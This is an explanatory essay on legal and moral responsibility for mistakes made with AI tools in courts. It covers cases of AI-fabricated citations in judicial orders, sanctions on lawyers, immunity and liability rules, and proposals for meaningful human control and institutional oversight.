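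This is a good answer to the wish for punishment. When lightning burns down a barn, we don't think justice has failed because nobody goes to prison. But a court, unlike lightning, acts on behalf of the state. So even if nobody deserves blame for the eleven weeks, the man can reasonably demand an explanation and a corrected record, and someone must have the job of providing them.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI creates some gaps in culpability but don't find this new or alarming. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and we accept this if the builders made the risk as low as they could. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show, because people disagree about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. The answer probably depends on the tool. A court can check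 a 12-question checklist against what released defendants went on to do, but it has no similar record for testing a model that drafts rulings.

**Choosing an opaque system.** Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, describe the view that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible for what it does, because they chose to deploy it. This seems persuasive for courts, since the ministry chose to buy the tool and defendants cannot refuse it.

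However, the choice to adopt a tool may have been a good one. Suppose a ministry buys an untested tool whose errors send people to jail. It deserves blame for risking their liberty. If it instead adopts a well-tested tool that makes fewer mistakes than judges working alone, it owes the same help to anyone jailed by mistake, but it has done nothing wrong.

Danaher raises a similar worry about holding company executives responsible for their robots in the way military commanders are held responsible for their troops. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was executed for crimes committed by troops he had lost contact with. He allegedly did not know what they had done, and many people think his execution was unjust.

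People can also accept responsibility that others could not fairly impose on them. Nyholm and Lang propose that people involved with opaque AI in healthcare voluntarily take some responsibility for harms for which they are not strictly to blame. Sir Colin Birss did something similar when he accepted responsibility for his judgment with the ChatGPT passage. Accepting responsibility gives the person harmed someone to turn to, but it would not make punishing a judge fair if no careful judge could have found the error.

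An organisation may meet the conditions for blame even if none of its staff do. Suppose the IT department knows that the tool often mixes up records, and the scheduling office knows that judges have no time to check them. Neither office knows the full danger, but the court service as a whole has both pieces of information and the power to act on them. Porter and colleagues hold that institutions can be morally to blame, and this seems a good example. The organisation is also better placed than any judge to prevent further mistakes.

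Blaming the organisation may not satisfy the public. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their companies fined. Officials may also use "the court service is responsible" to avoid examining what each of them did.

Christian List has suggested that some AI systems resemble organisations closely enough to bear a kind of responsibility. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) defend a more limited claim in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*. They imagine a self-driving taxi that runs over a man lying in the road because stopping would reduce its profits. They argue that the taxi shows a lack of good will, as a human driver who did the same would, and that it is fitting to disapprove of it. But they distinguish this kind of blame from deserving punishment or having a duty to explain. Even if they are right, blaming the software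 would not give the burglar an explanation or anything else he needs.

In the later paper, Danaher argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes good. Some choices are tragic because every option fails someone we owe something to. For example, doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People facing such a choice can pretend it isn't tragic, make it and live with the burden, or pass both the choice and the burden to somebody else. Passing the choice to a machine may spare everyone that burden, but only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

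Danaher makes this claim only for some cases. It might apply to a court deciding which of two equally urgent trials goes first. It is much less attractive for prison sentences, because a person who loses his liberty can reasonably expect an official to take responsibility for that decision. Keeping a human in the loop would also remove most of the benefit, since the judge who signs the order would still bear the burden.

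### How people assign blame in experiments

Most people in experiments find someone to blame, and sometimes they blame the machine. Kneer and Christen tested this with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. In one version the pilot was human, and in the other it was an AI system that could make its own decisions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

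In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI than when he had sent a human, though still less responsible than a human pilot. The average for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the AI and human versions. People seem to have shifted some of the blame from the pilot to the general without reducing the total much.

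These results apply only loosely to courts, because a judge approves each detention, whereas the general sends the pilot off but does not approve the bombing. A deliberate war crime also invites more blame than a mistaken risk score.

Lima and colleagues surveyed 3,315 US residents about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war, and repeated the study with a representative sample of 244. Participants wanted to punish the AI programs and robots, though less than the humans (averaging 1.42 versus 2.41 on a four-point scale). Yet on average they did not think that punishing a machine would deter it or achieve retribution. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay compensation.

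In Lima and colleagues' study, participants also blamed a machine's supervisor more when told the machine was supervised than when told it was completely autonomous. This may be reasonable, since a supervisor should have more control over a supervised machine. But it also suggests that if a court advertises that a person oversees its AI, that person will get more blame, even if nobody could have done the job well.

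Senior officials may avoid some blame by delegating to machines. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which people who delegated a task to a machine were punished less than those who delegated it to a human. If this also holds for courts, a minister who replaces an error-prone probation officer with an equally error-prone tool may face less criticism for the same mistakes.

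Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked in *Don't blame me* how responsible overseers themselves feel. Their 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their responsibility.

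Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than other participants. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. In the first nine emergencies the AI never removed the correct action, so the group with one action made the most accurate decisions, and no other restriction improved performance.

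Everyone in the group with one action was formally free to reject it, but they did so in only about 3% of their decisions. A judge who receives a single draft ruling is in a similar position, except that the judge can reject the draft and write a better one, while participants could not save the drone by rejecting every action. Feeling less responsible also does not make someone less responsible, and the participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake.

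Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add choices that aren't real. For instance, court software could offer a judge two draft rulings, one of which no competent judge would sign. The judge might feel more responsible for the result, but would have no more real choice than with a single draft.

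## Who can be disciplined, sued or made to pay?

An appeal court can overturn a judge's faulty ruling and give the case to another judge, but in the United States the person it harmed can almost never sue the judge for money. Courts punish lawyers much more readily. The companies that make the software are the hardest to hold responsible, partly because product liability law deals mostly with injuries and damaged property, not time in jail. In an American court, the man who spent eleven weeks in custody because of somebody else's conviction would probably get his record corrected and little else. A European court might make the state pay him, but he would have to show that his detention was unlawful and not merely mistaken.

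### The order with invented plaintiffs

In 2025 Mississippi banned diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in its public schools and universities. Teachers, students, parents and activist groups sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech. On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, the federal judge in the case (*Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*), temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the law.

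Much of the order was made up. According to PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), it mentioned eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and cited declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part. It also quoted words that were not in the law and claimed that the law had already ended programmes at three colleges.

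The state's lawyers asked for a clarification two days later. On 23 July Wingate replaced the order, dated the new version 20 July, and removed the original from the public record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) recounts that within a week the news site Mississippi Today had noticed that the replacement still cited a 1974 appeal decision nobody could find. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" and refused to put the original back. In August he issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the replacement order.

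Wingate gave no explanation until October, when he replied to a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant", and that someone had then filed an early draft without the usual checks, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He did not say whether he had read the draft before it was filed, or mention that the replacement also cited an invented case.

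On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Mississippi, cancelled the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) quotes the opinion at length, including Judge Jerry Smith's accusation that Wingate issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications". One of the three judges, Haynes, agreed only with the last paragraph of the opinion, according to Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), so only two supported the harshest language.

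To decide whether to replace Judge Wingate, the panel asked whether he would struggle to set aside findings that had turned out to be false. It then weighed the public's respect for the courts against the work a new judge would have to repeat. Wingate had cut the invented facts from his order without explaining why the order should still stand. The panel thought he would be tempted to prove that his first view had been right.

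AI was one reason Wingate's injunction failed, but the panel also held that he had got the law wrong, partly by accepting the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. The panel might have overturned the injunction for these legal errors even if it had contained no invented people. It also took the more unusual step of replacing the judge, largely because of how he had dealt with the false material.

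The correction was slow. The panel writes in its opinion that the non-existent case in the replacement order came to light at oral argument. That was on 31 August 2026, 13 months after a newspaper had reported the problem. Meanwhile, Mississippi could not enforce parts of its own law. The teachers, who had not written the faulty order, then lost their injunction and have to argue again before a new judge. Boston 25 News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* reports that the state could enforce the blocked parts unless the plaintiffs obtained a rehearing. The ruling did help the teachers by making clear that the law does not stop schools from discussing subjects such as civil rights and the Ku Klux Klan.

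### Neals and Oklahoma

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey made a similar mistake and kept his case. On 30 June 2025 he refused to dismiss an investor lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Three weeks later, the company's lawyer wrote to him. According to Grassley (2025), the lawyer complained that Neals had attributed to the defendants statements they denied making, quoted decisions that did not contain the quotations, and misreported how other cases had ended.

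Judge Neals withdrew the ruling. In late August he issued a corrected one that again refused to dismiss the suit against CorMedix, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. By finding the errors, CorMedix got reasons it could check but not a different result. Neals did at least write a new opinion, whereas Judge Wingate deleted the false parts of his and left the rest.

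In his reply to the senator's questions, Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. His ban on generative AI had only been verbal, and he has since put it in writing. He said that withdrawing the ruling had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". But *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the ruling to support their case.

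Both judges wrote to the same court official, a day apart, and parts of their letters match word for word, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The letters may well be accurate, but they read more like one agreed explanation than two independent accounts.

In Oklahoma, a state judge used ChatGPT himself rather than through a junior employee. He told an investigator from the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation that he had used it for research and had drafted an order citing two cases that do not exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). Facing a state investigator is more serious than receiving written questions from a senator, as federal judges did, even if no penalty follows.

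### A dispute over a dog

*Campos v. Munoz* (2026), reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, shows how a false citation can pass through several people who each assume someone else has checked it. Joan Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that had stayed with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's declaration relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, a nonexistent case presented as a 1984 decision of the California Supreme Court. She had found it in a Reddit article about pet custody that a paralegal friend had sent her.

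A court commissioner, sitting as a temporary judge, refused to order visits and told Torres's lawyer to write up the decision. The lawyer's text cited two invented cases, *Twigg* and one other, and the commissioner approved it. When Torres appealed, Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited both cases again. After Torres's side pointed out that they were invented, Bonar insisted they were real and supplied a date and further references for *Twigg*, which were also false. She later said she had assumed the citations had "already been vetted" because they were in the trial court's record.

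The appeals court agreed that the commissioner was wrong to rely on fictitious cases, but it let the order stand. Torres had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had drafted the order and not objected in time. Justia's *Animal / Dog Law Opinion Summaries* reports that the court fined Bonar $5,000 and referred her conduct to the State Bar. The commissioner, who faced no sanction in the opinion, is now a Superior Court judge, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

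There is good reason for the forfeiture rule, because without it a lawyer could put a false case into a draft order and reveal it only if the client lost. But Torres's lawyer had not invented *Twigg*, and was writing up a decision that the commissioner had already announced. There is no transcript to show whether the commissioner mentioned the cases aloud. The rule also leaves an order based on invented law in force, even though the court said that judges and lawyers share the duty to keep such law out.

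Eight days later the court added a footnote about checking citations. California's standard on AI seems to require checks only when judges or their staff use generative AI. The court said it was equally important for judges and staff who do not use it to verify the citations in lawyers' draft orders.

### Who can bring a case, and for what?

The table sets out the main routes, mostly as they work in the United States.

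| Against whom | Who can start | What they must show | What the injured person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, by appeal | A party | A serious error, usually raised in time | A new ruling or hearing |
| Judge, by discipline | Anyone | Misconduct, not just a wrong decision | Nothing directly |
| Judge, by a damages suit | The injured person | That the act was not judicial, or that the judge clearly had no jurisdiction | Money, in theory |
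| Court staff | The employer, or the injured person | A breach of workplace rules, or a legal wrong that immunity does not cover | Usually nothing |
| Lawyer | The court, the other side or the client | A failure to check, and for a client's suit, a resulting loss | Sometimes costs or damages |
| State or county | The injured person | An unlawful detention in Europe, or an unconstitutional policy in a US county | Compensation |
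| Provider | The injured person | A defect that caused a kind of harm the law covers | Compensation |

### Judges

An appeal is the most useful of the three routes against a judge, and for many people the only one that matters. It can free the man and give him a hearing with the right record, but it cannot give him back the eleven weeks. It may achieve nothing if nobody spots the mistake until he has left jail.

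Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a US federal judge, but a 1980 law lets the chief judge dismiss complaints directly related to the merits of a decision. This exclusion protects judges from complaints by losing parties who merely disagree with the ruling. It fits invented citations badly, because they appear in a ruling but don't reflect a difference of legal opinion. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, argues that judges can face sanctions for the same errors as lawyers, because ethics rules require judges to be competent and diligent. India's Supreme Court has treated reliance on nonexistent judgments as misconduct.

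Law professor Christina Frohock is more pessimistic. In Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*, she says nobody can compel such judges to explain what happened, and that they probably won't face discipline if they stay silent. The two judges later answered Grassley in writing, but a committee chairman's questions carry more weight than an ordinary litigant's. Even a successful complaint leads at most to measures such as a public reprimand or a temporary halt to new cases, because only Congress can remove a federal judge.

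Judicial immunity blocks nearly all suits for damages against judges. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without holding a hearing or telling the girl, who thought she was having her appendix out. She sued years later. The US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, because approving the petition was a judicial act and he had not acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". By that standard, a judge who signs a detention order after reading only the words "high risk" is also immune.

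Defenders of this rule usually argue that nearly every case has a loser, and that judges who feared lawsuits would decide cautiously instead of correctly. Judges who feared lawsuits might also defer more to AI, since Kentucky's bail reform suggested that following a recommendation can already shield a judge from blame. But the rule gives a judge who never opens the file the same protection from a damages suit as one who studies it carefully.

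### Staff

Employees can lose their jobs, but the person harmed has no say in it. Wingate and Neals both told Grassley that they had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk and the intern, but neither said what it was. Each judge gave the only account of what the junior person had done, so outsiders cannot tell whether the blame was fair. An intern who broke a clear rule deserves some blame, but an intern's mistake cannot end up in a federal court's ruling unless someone else also fails.

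US courts have generally extended the judge's immunity to law clerks who help with decisions. Court staff who do routine work have less protection. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who failed to produce a transcript, because her job did not involve the kind of judgement that immunity exists to protect.

The clerk who put the wrong conviction in the burglar's file might fall into this second group, but the burglar would still struggle to win a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that an official's carelessness alone does not violate the constitutional right to due process, so he would have to prove something worse to win a federal civil rights claim. He could sue for ordinary negligence in a state court, but special immunities often protect public employees there. Even if he won, few clerks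 could afford damages for eleven weeks of lost liberty.

### Lawyers

Lawyers are much easier to punish, because the court hearing their case can start proceedings itself, without having to prove that they meant to deceive anyone. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held the defence lawyer Stephen Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise a murder trial, and his brief included testimony from police witnesses who did not exist, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*. Aarons called it an honest mistake. The court also referred him to a disciplinary board, and a public defender took over the appeal of his client, who is serving a life sentence.

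Penalties vary widely. A lawyer in an Oregon district court had to pay $110,000, the highest fine yet according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). The same report says the state's Supreme Court fined another party $500 for unverifiable legal arguments but allowed them to file again. In a third Oregon case, the plaintiffs took less than 12 hours to respond to an order about false citations, and their response cited at least four more non-existent cases. The court dismissed their petition.

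A prosecutor who cites false law can keep someone in prison. Hannah Payne, who is serving life plus 13 years for murder in Georgia, asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, drafted most of the order denying it, and the judge signed it with the non-existent cases still in it. Payne's lawyer did not notice them either, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports. Leslie later identified another twelve citations from AI software that did not support her arguments, besides the nine the Georgia Supreme Court had already listed.

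In May 2026 that court barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months and told the trial judge to write a new order without help from either side. It also admonished the district attorney's office. Two justices objected to the admonishment because they thought the district attorney had apologised promptly and punished Leslie severely. In the opinion excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office, Over "Vehement" Dissent* (2026), the majority replied that it had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally, because Leslie had filed the false citations on the office's behalf.

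Payne got a new ruling even though her lawyer had missed the problem. Torres did not, probably because his own side had drafted his order, whereas the prosecution had drafted Payne's. Objecting early is safer. In *H.C. v. Contreras*, another 2026 case, published by California Courts, a mother sought a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer cited invented case law, and the mother's lawyer immediately told the judge. The judge still relied on some of it in refusing the order, so the appeal court reversed the decision.

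When a lawyer is fined, the money usually goes to the court rather than to the person harmed. Clients can sue their own lawyer for malpractice, but they normally have to prove that they would have done better without the mistake. Many US states also require a convicted client to get the conviction overturned first. Payne could not realistically sue Leslie, because prosecutors have absolute immunity for presenting the state's case.

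### The court and the state

It would often be fairest for the state to pay, because it runs the court, buys the software and decides how many cases a judge hears in a day. US law makes this difficult. The main federal civil rights statute does not allow damages suits against a state. It allows them against a county or city, but only if an official policy or custom caused the violation. The burglar would need to show, for example, that the county responsible for the records knew they were getting mixed up and chose to ignore it. State laws that compensate the wrongly convicted usually don't help people jailed before trial.

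Article 5(5) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone detained in breach of Article 5 an enforceable right to compensation, and the claimant doesn't have to prove that a particular official was at fault. In the United Kingdom, the Crown pays this compensation when a judge acted in good faith.

The breach is hard to prove. The Strasbourg court looks for a serious defect in the detention order, such as a gross and obvious irregularity, and a mistake later found by a higher court is not always enough. A judge who ignored the man's protest that the conviction wasn't his might well have committed such an irregularity, but a judge who had no hint of the error probably did not. The claim is therefore weaker when the software's mistake is harder to notice. Some countries avoid this problem for innocent people. Germany, for instance, pays a fixed daily sum to many people who were held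 before trial and then acquitted, regardless of who was at fault. A burglar who is convicted would not normally qualify.

Data protection law may offer the man a better route. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires police and courts to keep personal data accurate, and Article 56 requires member states to let people claim compensation for unlawful processing, including for non-financial harm. Another man's conviction in his file is plainly inaccurate data. He would sue the authority responsible for the record without having to challenge the judge's decision, though the authority would surely argue that he was jailed because of that decision and not because of the error in the record.

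### Why is the provider so hard to reach?

In April 2017 a New Jersey court released Jules Black, who was facing a gun charge. Days later, according to the lawsuit that followed, he shot and killed Christian Rodgers. To help judges decide on release, the state used the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers later tested in Dane County. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the foundation that developed the tool, arguing that it was a defective product.

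The Third Circuit, the federal appeal court for New Jersey, rejected the product liability claim in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020). It held that a product under the state's law is commercially distributed tangible property, or something closely similar. The foundation did not distribute the assessment commercially, and a formula for estimating risk was neither tangible property nor similar to it. The court added that information and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for spreading ideas would raise free-speech problems.

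The decision is not binding precedent, and a company that sells its tool for profit could not use the first reason, though it could still use the second. Courts may also be changing their minds about software. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, at least where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. That distinction is harder to draw for a risk score, because its design is almost entirely the method it uses to reach a recommendation.

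The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the provider was careless. Courts can order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The provider can't escape liability just because someone else's act, such as a judge's decision, contributed to the harm.

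But the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. Loss of liberty is not listed, and the directive's recitals exclude discrimination and purely economic loss as grounds for a claim. If the man developed depression in jail, he might recover money for the illness and for earnings he lost because of it. If he came out healthy but had lost his job and his flat, he would get nothing under the directive. He could still sue under national law, but he would generally have to prove fault.

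He would also have to find a defect in the software. It correctly added up what was in his file, but the file was wrong. The case for liability would be stronger if the formula had overstated the risk of everyone who had recently moved house.

The list of damage creates an awkward incentive, because a provider thinking only about its legal bills would prefer a tool that errs towards detention. Suppose a defective tool rates a dangerous man as low-risk, and after his release he injures the householder. Her injury is on the list, so she meets at least one requirement for a claim, although the provider would argue that the attacker and the judge were the real causes. If the tool instead rates a harmless man as high-risk and he goes to jail, his main loss is not on the list.

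In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, let courts presume that the defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. National law can cover wrongful detention, so the directive might have filled part of the gap.

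The proposal would probably not have helped the burglar much. One of its recitals said there was no need to cover harm from a human decision in which AI had only supplied information or advice, because people could trace such harm to the human. His claim would have fallen outside the proposal because a judge made the decision. But tracing the harm to the judge would not help him, because he cannot sue the judge.

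### How Australia pursued its officials

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the few cases in which investigators have tried to hold individual officials responsible for an automated decision process, although it was not a court system and did not use modern AI. From 2015 the government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights, which made many people appear to have been overpaid. It unlawfully pursued more than 400,000 people for debts.

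It took a public inquiry to establish who had known what about Australia's Robodebt scheme, as it did in Britain's Post Office scandal, where faulty accounting software led to wrongful convictions. The Australian royal commission reported in 2023 and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. It named only two of them, the former department heads Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025.

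The government cancelled the victims' debts or refunded what they had paid, settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The conduct inquiry led to fines, demotions and reprimands for officials who still worked for the government, but it could not punish those who had already left.

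## How can responsibility be fixed on named people in advance?

A court can decide who will answer for an AI tool's mistakes before anyone uses the tool, and so avoid much of the investigation that Robodebt required. It needs to give each person a task they are able to do and keep records of whether they did it. Writing a judge's name on a form without doing this makes the judge easier to blame but doesn't prevent mistakes.

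### Meaningful human control

The best-known theory of what the named person needs came from the debate about weapons. By 2015 many governments agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had defined this precisely enough to guide a designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a definition that they hoped would also work outside the military. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, because someone who only presses a button when a light comes on is also in the loop. For people to have meaningful control, a system must meet two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

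Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. One of their examples is an image classifier that seemed able to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A risk score has a similar flaw if it rises just because a man has recently moved house. A court can look for such flaws by changing one fact at a time. The recommendation probably shouldn't change if only the burglar's address does, but it probably should if a serious conviction is removed from his record.

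The system includes people and procedures as well as software, so a court can improve tracking without changing the code. If a self-driving car doesn't work well around cyclists, a city can build roads that keep the two apart. Similarly, if a court's tool doesn't work well for people with common names, the court could stop using it for them.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though none intends harm. A court would have the same problem if the provider's engineers knew that their tool confused people with similar names but the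 judge who signed every order did not.

People can also be responsible for an outcome because of something they did or failed to do earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but chose to drink. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit will allow them to do their duty, and the designers should make that check possible. Similarly, before the first hearing, a judge should ask what goes into a score.

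Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good results, because the people controlling a system may want the wrong thing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a system can also follow someone's immediate intention perfectly and fail their wider one. A judge who asks for a draft detention order will get one, even if the judge wants to detain only dangerous people and the person it names isn't dangerous.

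*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* argues that meaningful human control still gives too little explicit guidance for practice. Requiring "at least one person" is also a low bar, since one conscientious engineer could meet it while nobody in the courtroom understood the system. A court should also ask, for each mistake it can foresee, who could notice it and who could correct it. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses a table in this way to find where nobody could answer for what a self-driving car does.

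### Two men, one record

Suppose the error in the burglary case had a different cause. The police database contains two men called Daniel Marsh. The burglar was born on 3 August 1991 and the other man on 8 March 1991. The matching software treats 03/08 and 08/03 as the same date typed two ways, and merges the records. The burglar's record now includes the other man's robbery conviction and two missed court dates. The risk assessment tool adds up the points correctly and recommends detention.

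| Who | Duty | Could know | Could change | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Make the tool show what raised a score, and warn of conflicting identity details | That merged records are a common fault, but nothing about this man | The display and the warnings | Test reports, version history, fault notices to courts |
| Data custodian (police records office) | Keep records accurate and confirm doubtful merges | That the two dates of birth differ | The merge, and the copies already sent out | Merge log with the rule, the time and the approving officer |
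| Court administration | Choose the tool, staff its oversight and allow time for hearings | The tool's error rate and the judges' workload | The contract, the timetable and the staffing | Signed risk assessment, appointment letters, hearing lists |
| Overseer | Look for patterns, test the tool and stop it if necessary | That other merged records have turned up this month | Whether judges keep receiving scores | Fault register, test results, decisions to pause or continue |
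| Clerk | Compare the identity details on the report with those on the charge sheet | That the dates do not match | Whether the report reaches the judge | Timed and signed identity check |
| Judge | Ask the man about his record, decide and give reasons | What he says about the robbery | Whether he goes to jail | Recording of the hearing, provisional view, final reasons |

The last column matters most once the mistake comes to light. If the merge log shows that a records officer approved 300 merges in one afternoon, the officer was careless, and perhaps the manager who set the target was too. If the software merged the records without asking anyone, whoever approved the rule that allowed this is responsible. The clerk may be blameless, because the report might print only the burglar's date of birth and not the other man's. If the recording shows that the man said he had never robbed anyone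 and the judge moved on to the next question, the judge is also to blame. The records office would still be responsible, because it could have prevented the mistake weeks earlier.

Three of the six entries are organisations, and each of these organisations needs to name a person, such as the provider's head of testing or the official who signed the contract. When that person leaves, a successor should take over the role in writing on the same day. Otherwise, after a mistake, a court may find that the only person named on file has already left.

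Records of this kind can also make scapegoats of the people who sign them. If a clerk assigned forty identity checks an hour makes a mistake, her signature is evidence against her, but there may be no record of the administrator who set that workload. The court should therefore record workloads and refused requests for more time as carefully as the checks.

### Can the judge also be the overseer?

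*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that approving every case does not make somebody an overseer, because an overseer's role lies outside the chain of individual decisions. On this view, a court could save a salary by making the judge the overseer too, but deciding whether to follow each AI recommendation would not by itself make the judge an overseer.

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines what would happen if courts gave judges the oversight role that the AI Act requires. Banks considers the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to decisions made with AI, and concludes that overseeing these systems is too big a task for the judges who use them alone. Banks proposes involving judges in a different way that would meet the Act's requirements and protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

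A case from the Dutch probation services shows how much judges can't see about the risk estimates they receive. The services use a tool called OxRec to estimate the risk of reoffending for reports to prosecutors and judges, about 44,000 times a year. According to Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026), the justice inspectorate revealed in February 2026 that the formulas for prisoners and suspects had been swapped since 2018. The estimated risk may have been wrong, and usually too low, in about a quarter of reports, or some 11,000 a year. *Inspectie berispt reclassering om algoritme over recidivekans*, from the Dutch news agency ANP, adds that important settings came from data on Swedish prisoners, and that this data was 16 to 24 years old.

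No judge could have discovered the swapped formulas by reading one report carefully, but someone with access to the code and a few hundred test cases might have found them in a day. Managing the use and maintenance of algorithms is an overseer's job, and the inspectorate concluded that the probation services had not done it properly. The inspectors did not examine how many of the wrong scores probation officers and judges adopted, so nobody knows how much harm the swap did.

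*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight of judicial decision support systems* (2026) proposes giving oversight to dedicated bodies that would combine human design with human review. Such a body might include judges, who can recognize a misleading report, and technicians, who can test the software. It could decide which tools courts may use, collect judges' complaints and look for patterns across cases. The judge in each case would remain free to ignore the software's score. AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, which describes a doctoral project at two Dutch universities, gives another reason not to rely on individual judges alone. They may use their discretion so differently that decisions lose the consistency the software was supposed to bring.

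The proposal has two weak points. A body that tells judges how to treat scores could threaten their independence, so it should control the tool and not the rulings. Also, when a committee of twelve approves a mistake, it can happen that no member answers for it. One member should have the duty to act on a reported fault, even if the whole body sets general policy.

### Giving the overseer real authority

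Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct and the right motivation. An exhausted official does not have enough control over their own conduct, however well trained they are.

Formal authority to override an algorithm can be worthless if managers punish people for using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a Polish example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted Polish jobseekers into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny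 from above. Dutch probation officers could also reject OxRec's scores, but an internal podcast told them that their unaided judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss.

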